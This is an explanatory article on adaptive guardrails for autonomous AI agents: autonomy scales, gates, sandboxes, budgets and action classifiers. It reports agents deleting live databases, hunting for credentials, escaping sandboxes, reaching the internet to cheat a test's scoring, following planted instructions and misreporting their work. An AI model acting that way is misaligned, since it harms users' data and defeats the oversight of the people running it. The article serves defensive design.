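# Adaptive guardrails for autonomous AI agents: evaluation gates, phase gates and human checkpoints

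## What bounded autonomy is and where the idea comes from

Bounded autonomy is a way of building AI agents so that they act alone within set limits and must pass a gate, such as a test or a person's approval, before going beyond them. It lies between a chatbot, which only produces text for a person to act on, and an agent that can act freely in every system it can reach. Companies now give agents work with lasting effects, such as changing live software or moving money. A bounded design lets the agent do the routine part of that work unattended and requires a check before the part that is hard to undo. The guardrails are adaptive if they tighten or loosen depending on the situation or the agent's past results.

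### Agents, harnesses and guardrails

Researchers have never agreed on what "agent" means. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, trace the disagreement to 1970s computer science and find that leading companies still define the term differently. OpenAI's definition stresses that the system completes tasks independently, while Anthropic's stresses that the model directs its own steps and tool use. The confusion also affects users. In a 2026 study they cite, some people misjudged when they had to take over from an agent, and hesitated to give it instructions because they could not tell how far it would go. For questions of control, it is enough to define an agent narrowly as an AI model that uses tools in a loop to pursue a task.

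An online shop might use an agent to maintain its software. The agent can read and edit the code, run tests, change the database, deploy a new version to the live site and issue refunds. An engineer types, "Some customers say we charged them twice. Find the cause and fix it." The model responds with a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and its inputs. This first call might search the code for the payment function. The software around the model, called the harness, runs the search and feeds the result back to the model as text. The model then produces its next call, and the process repeats until it stops calling tools and reports back.

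The model can act on the database, or anything else in the outside world, only through the harness, which makes the harness the natural place for a check. In bounded autonomy, a guardrail is any limit or check outside the model's own judgment. A harness that blocks every write to the customer table is a guardrail, but an instruction asking the agent to leave customer records alone is not, because it works only as long as the model follows it.

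A check's false-negative rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks. Judging a check requires both rates, since one that blocks everything has a false-negative rate of zero. When dangerous actions are rare, even a low false-positive rate can make most alarms false. Suppose the shop's agent makes 10,000 tool calls in a month, of which 20 are dangerous, and a check misses 10% of the dangerous ones and blocks 1% of the harmless ones. It stops 18 dangerous calls, lets 2 through, and blocks about 100 harmless ones, so roughly 85% of the alarms that somebody has to deal with are false.

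### Capability, autonomy and the five user roles

An agent's capability is what it can do, and its autonomy is how far its designers let it act without its user. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability, so a highly capable agent that must consult its user before each action still has low autonomy. They also separate autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which shrinks when an agent has few tools. In their example, an agent that has only a calculator but runs all day in the background unwatched has little agency and a lot of autonomy. In the shop, taking away the refund tool would reduce the agent's agency, while requiring an engineer's signature to use it would reduce the agent's autonomy.

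Their scale has five levels, each named for what is left for the user to do. They illustrate it with an agent that researches and writes a report. Applied to the double charges, the scale looks like this:

| Level | User's role | How the work on the double charges goes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The engineer plans and leads the investigation. The agent suggests searches, summarises logs and completes code, and acts only on request. |
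| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, the engineer edits it and keeps the database work. Both work in parallel, and the engineer can take over the agent's part at any time. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks the engineer for knowledge and preferences. The engineer can pause it and request changes, but may have no direct way to take over. |
| 4 | Approver | The agent comes to the engineer only when it is stuck, needs a password or reaches a consequential action, such as a deploy. |
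| 5 | Observer | The agent finds the fault, fixes it, deploys and pays the refunds. The engineer can read the log and press an emergency off-switch. |

Feng and colleagues do not treat higher levels as better. Level 1 suits high-stakes expert work, and level 4 suits work with many small decisions where mistakes do little harm. They concede that the risks of level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They make exceptions for closed environments, where errors cannot reach the outside world, and for tasks so complex that human intervention would make the result worse.

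Level 4 is the one that most resembles bounded autonomy, and it is also where they leave the most awkward questions open. Users who have stopped paying attention may approve whatever appears in front of them. An agent with aims of its own could exploit that to win more freedom. And the agent has to recognise which actions are consequential enough to need approval, which it may get wrong. The distance between levels 4 and 5 can also be smaller than it looks: if an agent can earn money once its user clicks "approve", Feng and colleagues point out, its risks are close to those of an agent that earns money unaided. (They propose that outside bodies issue certificates capping an agent's level.)

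Autonomy can be defined separately from capability, but it is harder to measure separately. In the test that Feng and colleagues sketch, an agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and a user then gives it increasing help until it reaches a pass mark. An agent that passes alone counts as level 5, though its designers might have built the same agent to ask permission at every step. The test measures how much help an agent needs, which seems closer to capability than to a design choice.

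A single level for a whole agent is also too coarse for the shop. Its owners would probably be content to observe while the agent runs tests, would want to approve its deploys, and might let it do no more than suggest a large refund. A bounded design sets the level by kind of action, and it does so with six sorts of parts:

- Hard limits rule out some actions altogether, such as any refund above a fixed sum.
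- Evaluation gates are tests that a version of the agent must pass before the shop releases it or gives it more freedom.
- Phase gates are checks between the stages of one task, for instance between the agent's plan for the payment fix and its first edit.
- Human checkpoints are points at which the agent must wait for a person's decision.
- Automated reviewers are models or programs that allow or block tool calls in a person's place.
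- Rules that follow the record raise or lower the agent's autonomy level, usually for one kind of task, according to the logged outcomes of its past actions.

### Levels of automation

Most of the thinking behind bounded autonomy is older than language models. It is a close descendant of supervisory control, which Sheridan and Verplank (1978) favoured in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remote-controlled underwater vehicles with cameras and mechanical arms. Divers were reaching depths at which the work became too dangerous, and nobody knew how to build a robot that could do it alone. Under supervisory control, a computer runs the vehicle for short periods and under restricted conditions, while a person watches, reprograms it from time to time and can step in.

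The same work produced a ten-point scale of automation. In a later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan explains that the scale was meant to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or not. He adds that it was never intended to guide designers, though critics faulted it for not doing so. In the version that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000, the computer gives no help at level 1 and ignores the person at level 10. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, while at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person objects within a limited time. When a supervisor is away and doesn't respond, an agent at level 5 waits and an agent at level 6 acts, and this difference largely determines whether the design is safe.

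Parasuraman and colleagues also split the single scale into four, one for each function that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each function can have its own level of automation, so the shop's agent could collect and analyse payment logs without supervision but have no power to act on its diagnosis. This partly answers a standing objection to one-dimensional scales, that they imply more automation always means less human control.

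### Adjustable autonomy

Each level in Sheridan and Verplank's scale describes a system, but robotics researchers in the 1990s wanted the level to change while the system ran. *Adjustable Autonomy for Human-Centered Autonomous Systems on Mars* (Dorais, Bonasso and colleagues, 1998) describes NASA's work on this for a crewed Mars mission. A radio signal can take up to 40 minutes to reach Mars and return, which is too long for anyone on Earth to steer a rover over long distances, and driving it across dull terrain would waste the crew's time. But no rover of the time could carry out an order to go out for ten days and find something interesting. So the rover would drive itself over easy ground, and a crew member would take over, wholly or in part, where the ground became interesting or treacherous.

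Two of their observations carry over to software agents. First, "level of autonomy" can refer to several things: how complex a command the system accepts, how many of its subsystems it controls, when it may override a person, and how long it runs unattended. An agent can therefore have a high level of autonomy in one sense and a low level in another. Second, much of the cost of developing a system that can handle every situation alone goes toward situations it will hardly ever meet, so Dorais and colleagues thought it simpler to build one that can call on a person for help. They also wanted limits on people as well as on the software. While a crew member drove the rover, its software would keep that person from accidentally draining the batteries or tipping it over.

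The hard part turned out to be deciding when an agent should hand a decision to a person. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes Electric Elves, a set of software assistants that a research group at the University of Southern California used for its own meetings, meals and presentations. In the first version, each assistant learned from its user's past answers which decisions to make alone and which to pass to the user. At first it waited indefinitely for a reply, which left colleagues sitting in meeting rooms, not knowing whether the user was coming. The researchers then had the assistant act alone if the user did not reply within five minutes. One assistant cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because this time limit ran out. Tambe's assistant cancelled a meeting with the division director after overgeneralising from its training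 examples, and on another occasion volunteered Tambe for a talk he did not want to give. One assistant postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, correctly applying a rule it had learned.

These are small harms, but the mechanism is general, and Scerri and colleagues wrote it down. The expected value of the policy "ask the person, and act alone if no answer comes by time T" is

EU = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) · [Q_person(t) − W(t)] dt + P(no answer by T) · [Q_agent(T) − W(T)]

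Here P(t) is the probability density of an answer at time t, Q is the expected quality of a decision, taking into account the harm from errors, and W is the burden on everyone else of having waited that long. The first term covers cases where the person answers in time, and the second covers cases where the agent falls back on its own judgment. A time limit helps only if the agent's own decision at time T is good enough to justify not waiting longer, which was not the case for cancelling the weekly meeting.

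To fix this, the researchers let the assistant plan a sequence of moves, including ones that gain time with little disruption, such as a single 15-minute postponement. The shop's agent might likewise switch off the faulty payment option while it waits for the engineer. The group ran the revised system around the clock for months, over many thousands of decisions. Scerri and colleagues, who both built and used the system, judged those decisions consistently sensible. Some users still wanted guarantees, so the researchers added constraints that could forbid or force particular actions regardless of the calculation's result. In today's terms, these are hard limits on top of an adaptive policy.

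In *The Agentic Company OS*, Larsen and Moghaddam (2026) count adjustable autonomy among the ancestors of current agent systems. They argue that such designs stayed in the laboratory because engineers had to hand-code every piece of shared knowledge before a machine could use it, whereas a language model can read a company's ordinary documents. This explanation is plausible, but the paper is a position paper and tests nothing. Their own proposal makes autonomy adjustable again by setting a level of trust for each of an agent's skills.

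### Stage gates

The gates have a separate origin, in management. Robert Cooper, a business professor at McMaster University in Canada, set out the method in *Stage-gate systems* (1990) as a tool for managing new products. As Cooper explains in *The Stage-Gate Product Innovation System*, a company divides the path from idea to launch into fixed stages and puts a gate before each one. At each gate, managers review the results so far and decide whether to fund the next stage, which usually costs more. The aim is to stop bad ideas before the company has spent much on them.

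Cooper cites industry studies in which about 75% of American product developers used some form of the method. Its popularity is weak evidence that gates work, though. A review of the method's history, *Structuring and managing the new product development process*, credits structured processes with a higher success rate, but it relies on Cooper's own research for that claim.

In a later paper, Cooper criticized the stage-gate systems of the day as slow and bureaucratic, and proposed gates that depend on the situation and can let a project through on conditions. His criticism applies more strongly to agents, because an agent can reach a gate every few minutes, while a product team reaches one every few months. A conditional gate in the shop might hold back a deploy only if the change touches payment code, and let a spelling correction go live at once.

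## How agents go beyond their task

Whoever sets the condition on such a gate has to know how agents go wrong. These failures are often called runaway behaviour, a loose term for anything an agent does beyond what its user authorised. Many recorded cases are more mundane than the name suggests, such as an overwritten file or a deleted folder.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an article about its coding agent's permission system, gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: it is overeager, it makes an honest mistake, an attacker has planted instructions in something it reads, or it pursues a goal of its own. Loops that burn resources are a fifth kind of problem, because they can do damage without any single dangerous action. Anthropic argues that the defence in all four of its cases is to block the action. That is true once a check has recognised the action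 as dangerous, but the signs of danger differ for each kind of problem.

### Five kinds of runaway behaviour

An overeager action is meant to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. The shop's agent, told to fix the double charges, might also refund every customer who seems affected. Anthropic keeps an internal log of such incidents. In one, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code). The agent issued a command to delete the branches on the shared server that matched a pattern, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. In another, a deploy command failed a preliminary check, and the agent ran it again without the check. In a third, the agent met a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other credentials instead of asking for permission.

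All three actions served the user's goal, so a gate that checks for hostile or irrelevant behaviour would not have flagged them. To catch them, a gate would have to compare each action with what the user said, and not treat a vague request as permission for anything irreversible. The same deletion would have been fine if the user had named the branches and the server.

An agent makes an honest mistake when it misjudges how much an action affects. It might mistake a shared database for a test copy, or a colleague's branch for its own. In one case from Anthropic's log, a user wrote "cancel my job". The agent looked through the jobs running on a group of shared computers and tried to delete the one with the most similar name, though it could have belonged to somebody else. A gate that checks only the conversation will have difficulty catching this, because the request and the action appear to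 match. It needs outside information, such as who owns the job, whether the database holds live data and how many records the command will affect.

The standard example of a loop is a pair of agents that talked to each other for at least nine days. It comes from *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), in which twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break six agents that had email accounts, a chat server and unrestricted use of the command line on their own virtual machines. A researcher who did not own the agents deliberately set up the loop by telling two of them to answer each other's messages, each time with a follow-up question. In *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, Marín and Chaudhary (2026) cite the loop, along with other results from the study's eleven failure cases, as evidence of how badly agents can fail. They mention that the study was adversarial,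 but not that somebody had asked for the loop. The loop also used only about 60,000 tokens, roughly the text of a short novel.

In a less famous but seemingly more troubling part of the same experiment, the researcher asked an agent to monitor a file that the monitoring itself would change. The agent started two background programs with no end condition and reported that the setup was complete. When asked what would happen with ten such files, it correctly listed the problems, then left both programs running and offered to build a larger version. On a simpler task of this sort, it had stopped by itself after about three minutes. To catch a loop, a gate has to count calls, money and time across the whole task, and check what is still running after the agent reports success.

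Planted instructions, known as prompt injection, are text in a file, web page or message that the agent treats as a command. For example, a customer could write to the shop's support address and tell the agent to refund order 1182 in full. The model receives this message as text, just like the engineer's request. A gate would have to either track where each instruction came from or judge the action only against what the user asked for. Attackers often don't need to hide the instruction. The agents that Shapira and colleagues tested carried out most requests from people who did not own them, and one gave a stranger a list of 124 emails, most of which were unrelated to that person.

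Asking for confirmation does not help if the wrong person can give it. In another of the eleven cases, a researcher asked an agent to delete an email containing a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting email, so it proposed resetting the email account. The researcher approved this and confirmed it when the agent double-checked, but the account belonged to somebody else. The owner had to set up the agent's email again by hand, and the secret was still in the online mailbox.

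An agent with a goal of its own is probably the hardest kind to catch, because its explanations may serve that goal too. A gate would have to ignore those explanations and check for actions that no user's request accounts for, such as collecting credentials or editing the log used to set the agent's autonomy level. Anthropic wrote that it did not see agents pursuing their own goals in practice, though it tests for this in every model it releases.

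### Causes of damage in 290 public reports

Anthropic's log covers one company's agents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents in 13 harnesses misusing their access to files. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026, and 205 of them came from GitHub issues, where users report faults in software. The rest came from social media, product forums, blog posts and the National Vulnerability Database, a public register of security flaws. The researchers excluded duplicates and any case in which the user had explicitly requested the destructive action.

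They classed 158 reports as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrated attacks and 83 as weaknesses without demonstrated harm. To find the causes, they analysed 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, and then reviewed its labels and refined their definitions. One report can have several causes, so the counts overlap:

| Where a cause lay | Reports | Main forms |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 168 | Pursued the wrong goal (76); did not follow the user's explicit instructions (56); went beyond the scope of the task (50); used a tool incorrectly (27); followed planted instructions (21) |
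| Harness | 218 | Existing guardrails failed to prevent the misuse or got in the way of legitimate work (147); fixed rules were too loose or too strict for the task (130) |
| User | 105 | Had let the agent act without asking (80); saw an approval request that did not make the effect clear (31) |

The three totals add up to 491, or about 1.7 per report. Damage often required more than one failure: the model erred, the harness let the action through, and in many cases nobody was reviewing it. Zhong and colleagues link the 80 unreviewed cases to approval fatigue, the decline in attention when a person has to approve many actions.

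The 56 cases of unfollowed instructions support the distinction between an instruction and a guardrail. In 28 of them, the harness shortened a long session and dropped the instruction from the model's context, the text the model can take into account. Zhong and colleagues point out that a better model alone cannot fix this, because the model no longer has the instruction.

A gate also cannot rely on the agent to admit what it did. In the incidents and attacks where the agent's reaction is known, 68% of the time it carried on as if nothing had happened, and another 11% of the time it made false statements, such as inventing test results. Where the reports show whether the user could recover, 40% of the harm was permanent. Harm outside the project folder appeared in 42% of reports, so a gate that monitors only the project would miss much of the harm.

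The harness total calls for the most caution. It includes the 83 reports of weaknesses without demonstrated harm, and people who complain to a product's developers tend to describe a fault in the product. Zhong and colleagues also proposed a remedy, a file system that takes over much of the harness's job. The small number for planted instructions may be too low, because stolen credentials leave no visible damage and the victim may never discover the theft.

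### Three incidents and the missing checks

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent made by Replit, a coding platform. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the live system. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted the live database anyway, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it himself.

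By SaaStr's own account, Lemkin warned the agent about the freeze eleven times in capital letters, but the platform had no way to enforce it. Development work also shared a database with live data, which he had not realised. The setup therefore lacked two hard limits, a barrier between test data and live data and a freeze enforced by the harness. Replit soon announced the first, along with a planning mode in which the agent can discuss changes but not make them. SaaStr doubts that this mode amounts to a real freeze. The agent also wrote that it had "panicked", which the press repeated. This is poor evidence of the cause, because a model's explanation after the event is just more generated text, and this agent had already been wrong about the backups.

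The deletion at PocketOS, a rental management platform, in April 2026 looks more like an honest mistake. A coding agent working in a test environment deleted the company's live database and all its backups in nine seconds, which is all the time an engineer watching its log would have had to switch it off. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database, puts the outage at 30 hours. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, Crane, who was using the agent at PocketOS, blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. The hosting company, Railway, allowed one call to erase the data and the backups stored beside it without any confirmation, and the agent's access token was valid well beyond the test environment. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI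 wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, also treats the case as one for guardrails. A narrower token or a confirmation step could have prevented the loss, and a backup stored elsewhere would have limited it.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a much larger incident in July 2026, during a cybersecurity test that asks agents to find and exploit a weakness in a piece of software. The agents were meant to work separately and offline, but they got onto the internet, communicated through an improvised message board, and broke into both OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents rarely gave up, even when a task looked impossible.

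OpenAI let two researchers from METR, an evaluation group, and one from Redwood Research, a safety organisation, examine the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored so that they could pass off cheating as a real solution. In their written reasoning, agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their task, but they joined it anyway.

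This incident involved more than one kind of runaway behaviour. At first, agents pursued an assigned goal by unauthorised means. Then they took orders from one another, much as they might follow instructions planted in text. One agent hesitated over an unauthorised action, then went ahead after another posted "GO". Some stopped working on their own tasks and gathered access for the group, which comes close to having a goal of their own. A gate that compared each action with the assigned task could justifiably have blocked all of this, whatever the motive.

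OpenAI had such gates, including the automated reviewers and classifiers that protect its customers and the monitors that read a model's reasoning, but they did not cover this test. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from this incident, and METR's investigation did not cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards are.

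An OpenAI team had also noticed warning signs in late May, when it saw the message board and some forbidden internet access, but the people who led the response to a related outage in early July did not recognize their significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that a security tool raised an alert on June 27, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. The missing check was a rule about which signs must stop a run and who must be told about them, and OpenAI has since said it is making those rules clearer. According to Axios, Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that their models also hacked real systems during testing.

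### Incident reports and base rates

None of these cases reveals how often agents go beyond their task. The number of public reports is a product of three quantities:

reports = sessions × share of sessions with harm × share of harmful sessions that somebody reports

We know how many incidents were reported, but not how many sessions were run or what share of harmful sessions users reported. Suppose that coding agents ran 100 million sessions in the period that Zhong and colleagues studied. If users publicly reported one harmful session in 100, the 158 confirmed incidents would imply harm in about one session in 6,300. If they reported one in 10,000, it would be about one in 63. Both reporting rates are invented, and the 290 reports can't show which is closer to the truth. For the same reason, we can't conclude that Claude Code is more dangerous than GitHub's Copilot because 97 reports concern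 Claude Code and only 28 concern Copilot.

The same problem makes it hard to identify causes. Users had let the agent act without asking in 80 of the 290 reports, or 28%. Finding out whether this practice raises the risk would require counting uneventful sessions as well. If 28% of all sessions ran that way, the figure would be no evidence that it does.

Red-teaming doesn't show how often agents go beyond their task either. Shapira and colleagues say they did not try to estimate a rate, because they set out to prove that certain failures are possible, which takes only one example. Outside the attacks, their agents often showed too little initiative, usually going back to their owners for detailed instructions even when told to act autonomously. Faulty scheduling software may explain part of this.

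## Hard limits: permissions, sandboxes, budgets and emergency stops

Since nobody knows how often agents go beyond their task, it makes sense to start with guardrails that work whatever the rate is. A hard limit applies to every agent, including one with a spotless record. Suppose the shop's payment provider refuses any refund above $50 and stops paying refunds after $500 in a day. Then the most the shop can lose through wrong refunds is

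maximum loss = $500 × number of days until somebody notices

and this holds whether the agent errs once a year or a hundred times an hour. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* calls this capping the "blast radius", the damage a failure could do. Better training makes failures less likely, but the blast radius grows with every system that an agent can reach.

### Instructions in the prompt and limits outside the agent

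The easiest way to set a limit is to write it in the prompt, and many developers do nothing more to enforce it. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026), a study of how agent software uses its models, found that for 67% of the constraints in prompts, the program never checked whether the model had complied. These unchecked constraints included 268 rules that ordinary code could have checked, such as a maximum length for a list.

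An instruction can also get lost when the harness shortens a long session, as in some of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reproduced this fault in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They asked an agent to suggest emails to delete, but not to act until told. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing until the harness replaced the conversation with a summary. After that, a message such as "continue" led it to delete emails in 30 of the 100 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left the instruction out. Repeating the instruction after the summary reduced the number to 13, so the agent sometimes disobeyed even when the instruction was still in its context. In wider tests, storing such instructions separately from the summary preserved over 90% of them, compared with 17% for ordinary summaries.

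Prohibitions may also weaken while they are still in the model's context. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, loaded extra tool descriptions into long conversations and tracked which rules the models still followed. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points 73% of the time at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but it always included a required incident number. Monitoring only the incident number would have missed the decline. Gemma 4 31B almost never broke the ban. All the rules concerned formatting, so it is unclear whether bans on dangerous actions weaken in the same way.

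In *ElephantBroker*, a design for controlling agents, Lupascu and Lupascu (2026) estimate that models follow rules in the prompt about 95% of the time, but they don't explain how they arrived at this figure. If it is right and each occasion is independent, an agent with 20 occasions to break a rule has a 64% chance of breaking it at least once.

A limit outside the model also holds when the user asks for a harmful action. In an internal exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving a coding agent a prompt that looked routine but told it to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the request came from the user, a check that compares actions with the user's wishes would not have flagged it. Blocking the network or making the credentials file unreadable to the agent would have stopped the transfer.

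The limit should also run outside the agent's own process. An agent with a command line may be able to edit the settings of a check that runs on the same machine with the same permissions. It cannot edit settings on the payment provider's servers, so a refund cap is stronger there than in the harness.

### Least privilege and deny by default

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task needs. Deny by default means refusing any action that nobody has explicitly allowed. The alternative, a list of forbidden actions, works only if its author has thought of every dangerous action, and capable models are good at finding routes the list doesn't cover.

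The Australian Signals Directorate wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with five other cyber agencies from the US, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The guidance illustrates the risk with an agent that installs security patches and can write to every file on a device. An insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. It could not have done so if it had write access only to the software it patches. The guidance also recommends making credentials expire when the job is done and barring agents from changing their own privileges. Its overall advice is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would presumably rule out refunds.

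*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) presents a system that grants permission one tool call at a time. The model proposes a call with a stated purpose, and a policy engine outside the model decides whether to issue a signed permit. A gateway then checks the permit before it forwards the call. In the paper's banking example, a permit to send money allows one call and expires after 30 seconds. The agent must already hold a permit to look up the balance, and the recipient must appear in the user's request or another trusted source. An attacker who plants an account number in a document might cause the model to propose a transfer, but the policy engine would still refuse the permit. The policy can also forbid combinations, such as reading sensitive data and contacting outsiders in the same session.

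Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested the system on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 949 cases in which attackers plant instructions to divert an agent. The attacks' success rate fell from 46% to 5% with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and from 33% to zero with the newer GPT-5.4. Each check took less than 0.2 milliseconds. When there was no attack, the agents' task completion rates fell by 3.1 and 7.2 percentage points, respectively. The loss could be larger in practice, because the researchers knew the benchmark's user tasks when they wrote the policies, whereas a company can't list its engineers' requests in advance. They have not yet tested the system against attackers who adapt to it.

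### Sandboxes

A sandbox is an environment in which the operating system or a virtual machine restricts the files and network addresses that a program can reach. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains why it needs both restrictions. An agent with open network access could send out any secret file it can read, and one with open file access could break out of the sandbox and gain network access.

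Hard limits can give an agent more freedom. When Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code that allowed writing only in the project folder and no network access by default, permission prompts fell by 84%, though this does not show that damage fell too. Permissions within a sandbox can be finer than on or off. Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, can open a folder as read-only, as writable, or as writable without deletion. The last option prevents the agent from deleting the folder, but presumably not from overwriting a file.

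Sandboxes tend to leak through openings that their designers left on purpose. Anthropic's Cowork agent could contact only approved addresses, which had to include Anthropic's own servers. An outside researcher showed that, even with the sandbox working as designed, a planted file could make the agent upload a user's documents to an attacker's account on those servers. Anthropic now treats approving an address as permitting everything that can be done there. In its experience, standard components such as virtual machines held up, while the parts its own engineers built around them failed. Isolation also prevents a customer's security software from monitoring activity inside the virtual machine.

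Agents have also escaped sandboxes without help, so the strength of a hard limit depends on the software that enforces it. Anthropic has seen its models escape to finish a task, and in July OpenAI's agents reached the internet from a test that was meant to be offline.

### Budgets and loop detection

A sandbox does not stop an agent from repeating a permitted action ten thousand times. *SPOQ* (2026), a paper on running many coding agents together, reports that one runaway agent used about $15 of model time before anyone noticed. It estimates that ten or more agents running in parallel could cost more than $100 an hour. Its remedy is to warn at 80% of a budget, slow the agent at 90% and halt it at 100%.

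When the check happens matters too. *Token Budgets* (2026), a catalogue of 63 incidents in which agents overran their budgets, points out that a cap on the number of calls does not cap spending, because calls differ in price. A check after each call catches the overrun one call too late. The safest rule is to make a call only if

spent so far + highest possible cost of this call ≤ budget

This works only if the cost estimate is high enough. In one test, a version of the check that underestimated the cost let spending reach 168% of the cap.

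*Persistent Billable State* (2026), a study of attacks that run up a victim's bill, combines several caps. Depending on the strictness setting, an agent may take 3, 5 or 10 consecutive turns with tools and make 10, 15 or 30 tool calls in total. The system also measures how much the model's input grows from one turn to the next. A harness usually resends the whole conversation at every turn, so a loop that keeps adding text costs more each time. Thirty calls is too few for much real engineering work, and the shop would probably need a higher total with a stricter cap on repeats. *AgentLTL* (2026) compares two ways to treat repeats of a forbidden call. One blocks the call with a warning but lets an identical second attempt through. The other is a hard limit because it ends the run after three violations of the same rule.

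No single budget stops every loop. The nine-day conversation between two agents in Shapira and colleagues' study stayed well under the loosest session cap in *Persistent Billable State*, 200,000 tokens, but a one-hour time limit would have ended it. A background program that an agent leaves running may use no tokens at all, so the harness has to limit the running time of both the agent and the programs it starts.

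### Emergency stops

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum introduction*, part of an Australian government standard, calls for kill switches, rollback and secure decommissioning, so that staff can halt an agent quickly and restore the last safe state. Programs the model started may keep running after staff halt it, and its credentials stay valid. The shop should therefore revoke the credentials first, which cuts off both the agent and its programs from the database and the payment system. Then it can end the programs and undo half-finished changes, though not refunds that customers have already received.

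A person may also be too slow to stop an agent, as in the nine-second deletion at PocketOS, and an automatic stop can react faster. In Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's system, an agent starts with a trust score of 0.8, and each refused request or abnormal result multiplies the score by 0.7. After two such events in a row, the agent loses permission to write. After three, the score is 0.27, and the system revokes all the agent's permits and isolates it. They tried 23 settings and report that none blocked legitimate work, but each trial contained only one legitimate request. This stop would not have saved PocketOS, because the first bad call did all the damage, and preventing that requires judging an action before it runs.

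### Action classes and the resolver

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend classifying an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. They also want designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions need approval. This removes one problem Feng and colleagues left open, that an agent may fail to recognise a consequential action.

Classifying a refund is easy, because it has its own tool and a stated amount. Commands are harder, since an agent can write endless variations of them. Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, describe a program for this called a resolver, which their company, Pheo, sells. It has 33 classes ranked by severity, each with a pattern that recognises matching commands:

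ρ(c) = the most severe class whose pattern matches command c, or "shell execution" if none matches

If the shop's agent writes one command that updates a help page and then deploys the site, the command matches two classes, and the resolver returns the more severe one, "deploy". An unfamiliar command falls into the general class, where a person must review each command until the agent has earned an exemption. The agent can never earn an exemption for the 13 classes with a severity of 75 or more, which include deploys, destructive commands, reading credentials, changing access rights and running code fetched from the internet. For the other 20 classes, the evidence needed for an exemption depends on how much risk the owner accepts.

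The resolver contains no language model and reads only the command, so an agent's explanation can't affect its result, and an auditor who reruns the same version will get the same result.

The median check takes 67.6 milliseconds, and 95% take no more than 81.1. Nearly all of that time is spent starting the program. For the shop's 10,000 calls a month, the total delay would be about 11 minutes. Record-keeping could become a bigger burden, because each check adds about 12 kilobytes to a log. In one run, the system slowed from 67 checks a second to under 20 as the log grew.

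The resolver's weak point is coverage. Taneja and Weber rewrote dangerous commands in 59 ways that left their effect unchanged, and measured how often the resolver still assigned a severe enough class. It did so in 75% of cases, but the kinds of rewrite it handles well had more cases. When each kind counts equally, the figure falls to 52%, which they use as their headline result. The main gap is built into the design, since a check on single commands cannot detect harm that arises only from a sequence. Better patterns would not close this gap, because the check would need to track earlier calls.

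In a live test, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 tried to install 53 add-ons from a public registry. With 23 of them, it attempted an action in one of the 13 permanent classes, and the gate held or blocked all 23. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the agent was not trying to get past the gate and the count seems to rest on the resolver's own labels, which would omit any dangerous command the resolver misread. The gate also runs on the agent's own machine, and Taneja and Weber concede that an agent with command-line access can disable it.

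### ElephantBroker's table of domains and levels

In ElephantBroker, Lupascu and Lupascu sort actions by subject instead of severity, using ten domains that include finance, communication, data access and code changes. Each domain has one of four permission levels: the agent may act freely, act and have the action logged, act only after approval, or never act. The levels depend on the agent's role. A coding agent may change code freely in a test environment, needs approval in production and may never take financial actions. An agent in a managerial role may reorganise goals freely but never change code. A company can make any of these levels stricter, and further safety checks can make the level stricter for a particular action but never looser.

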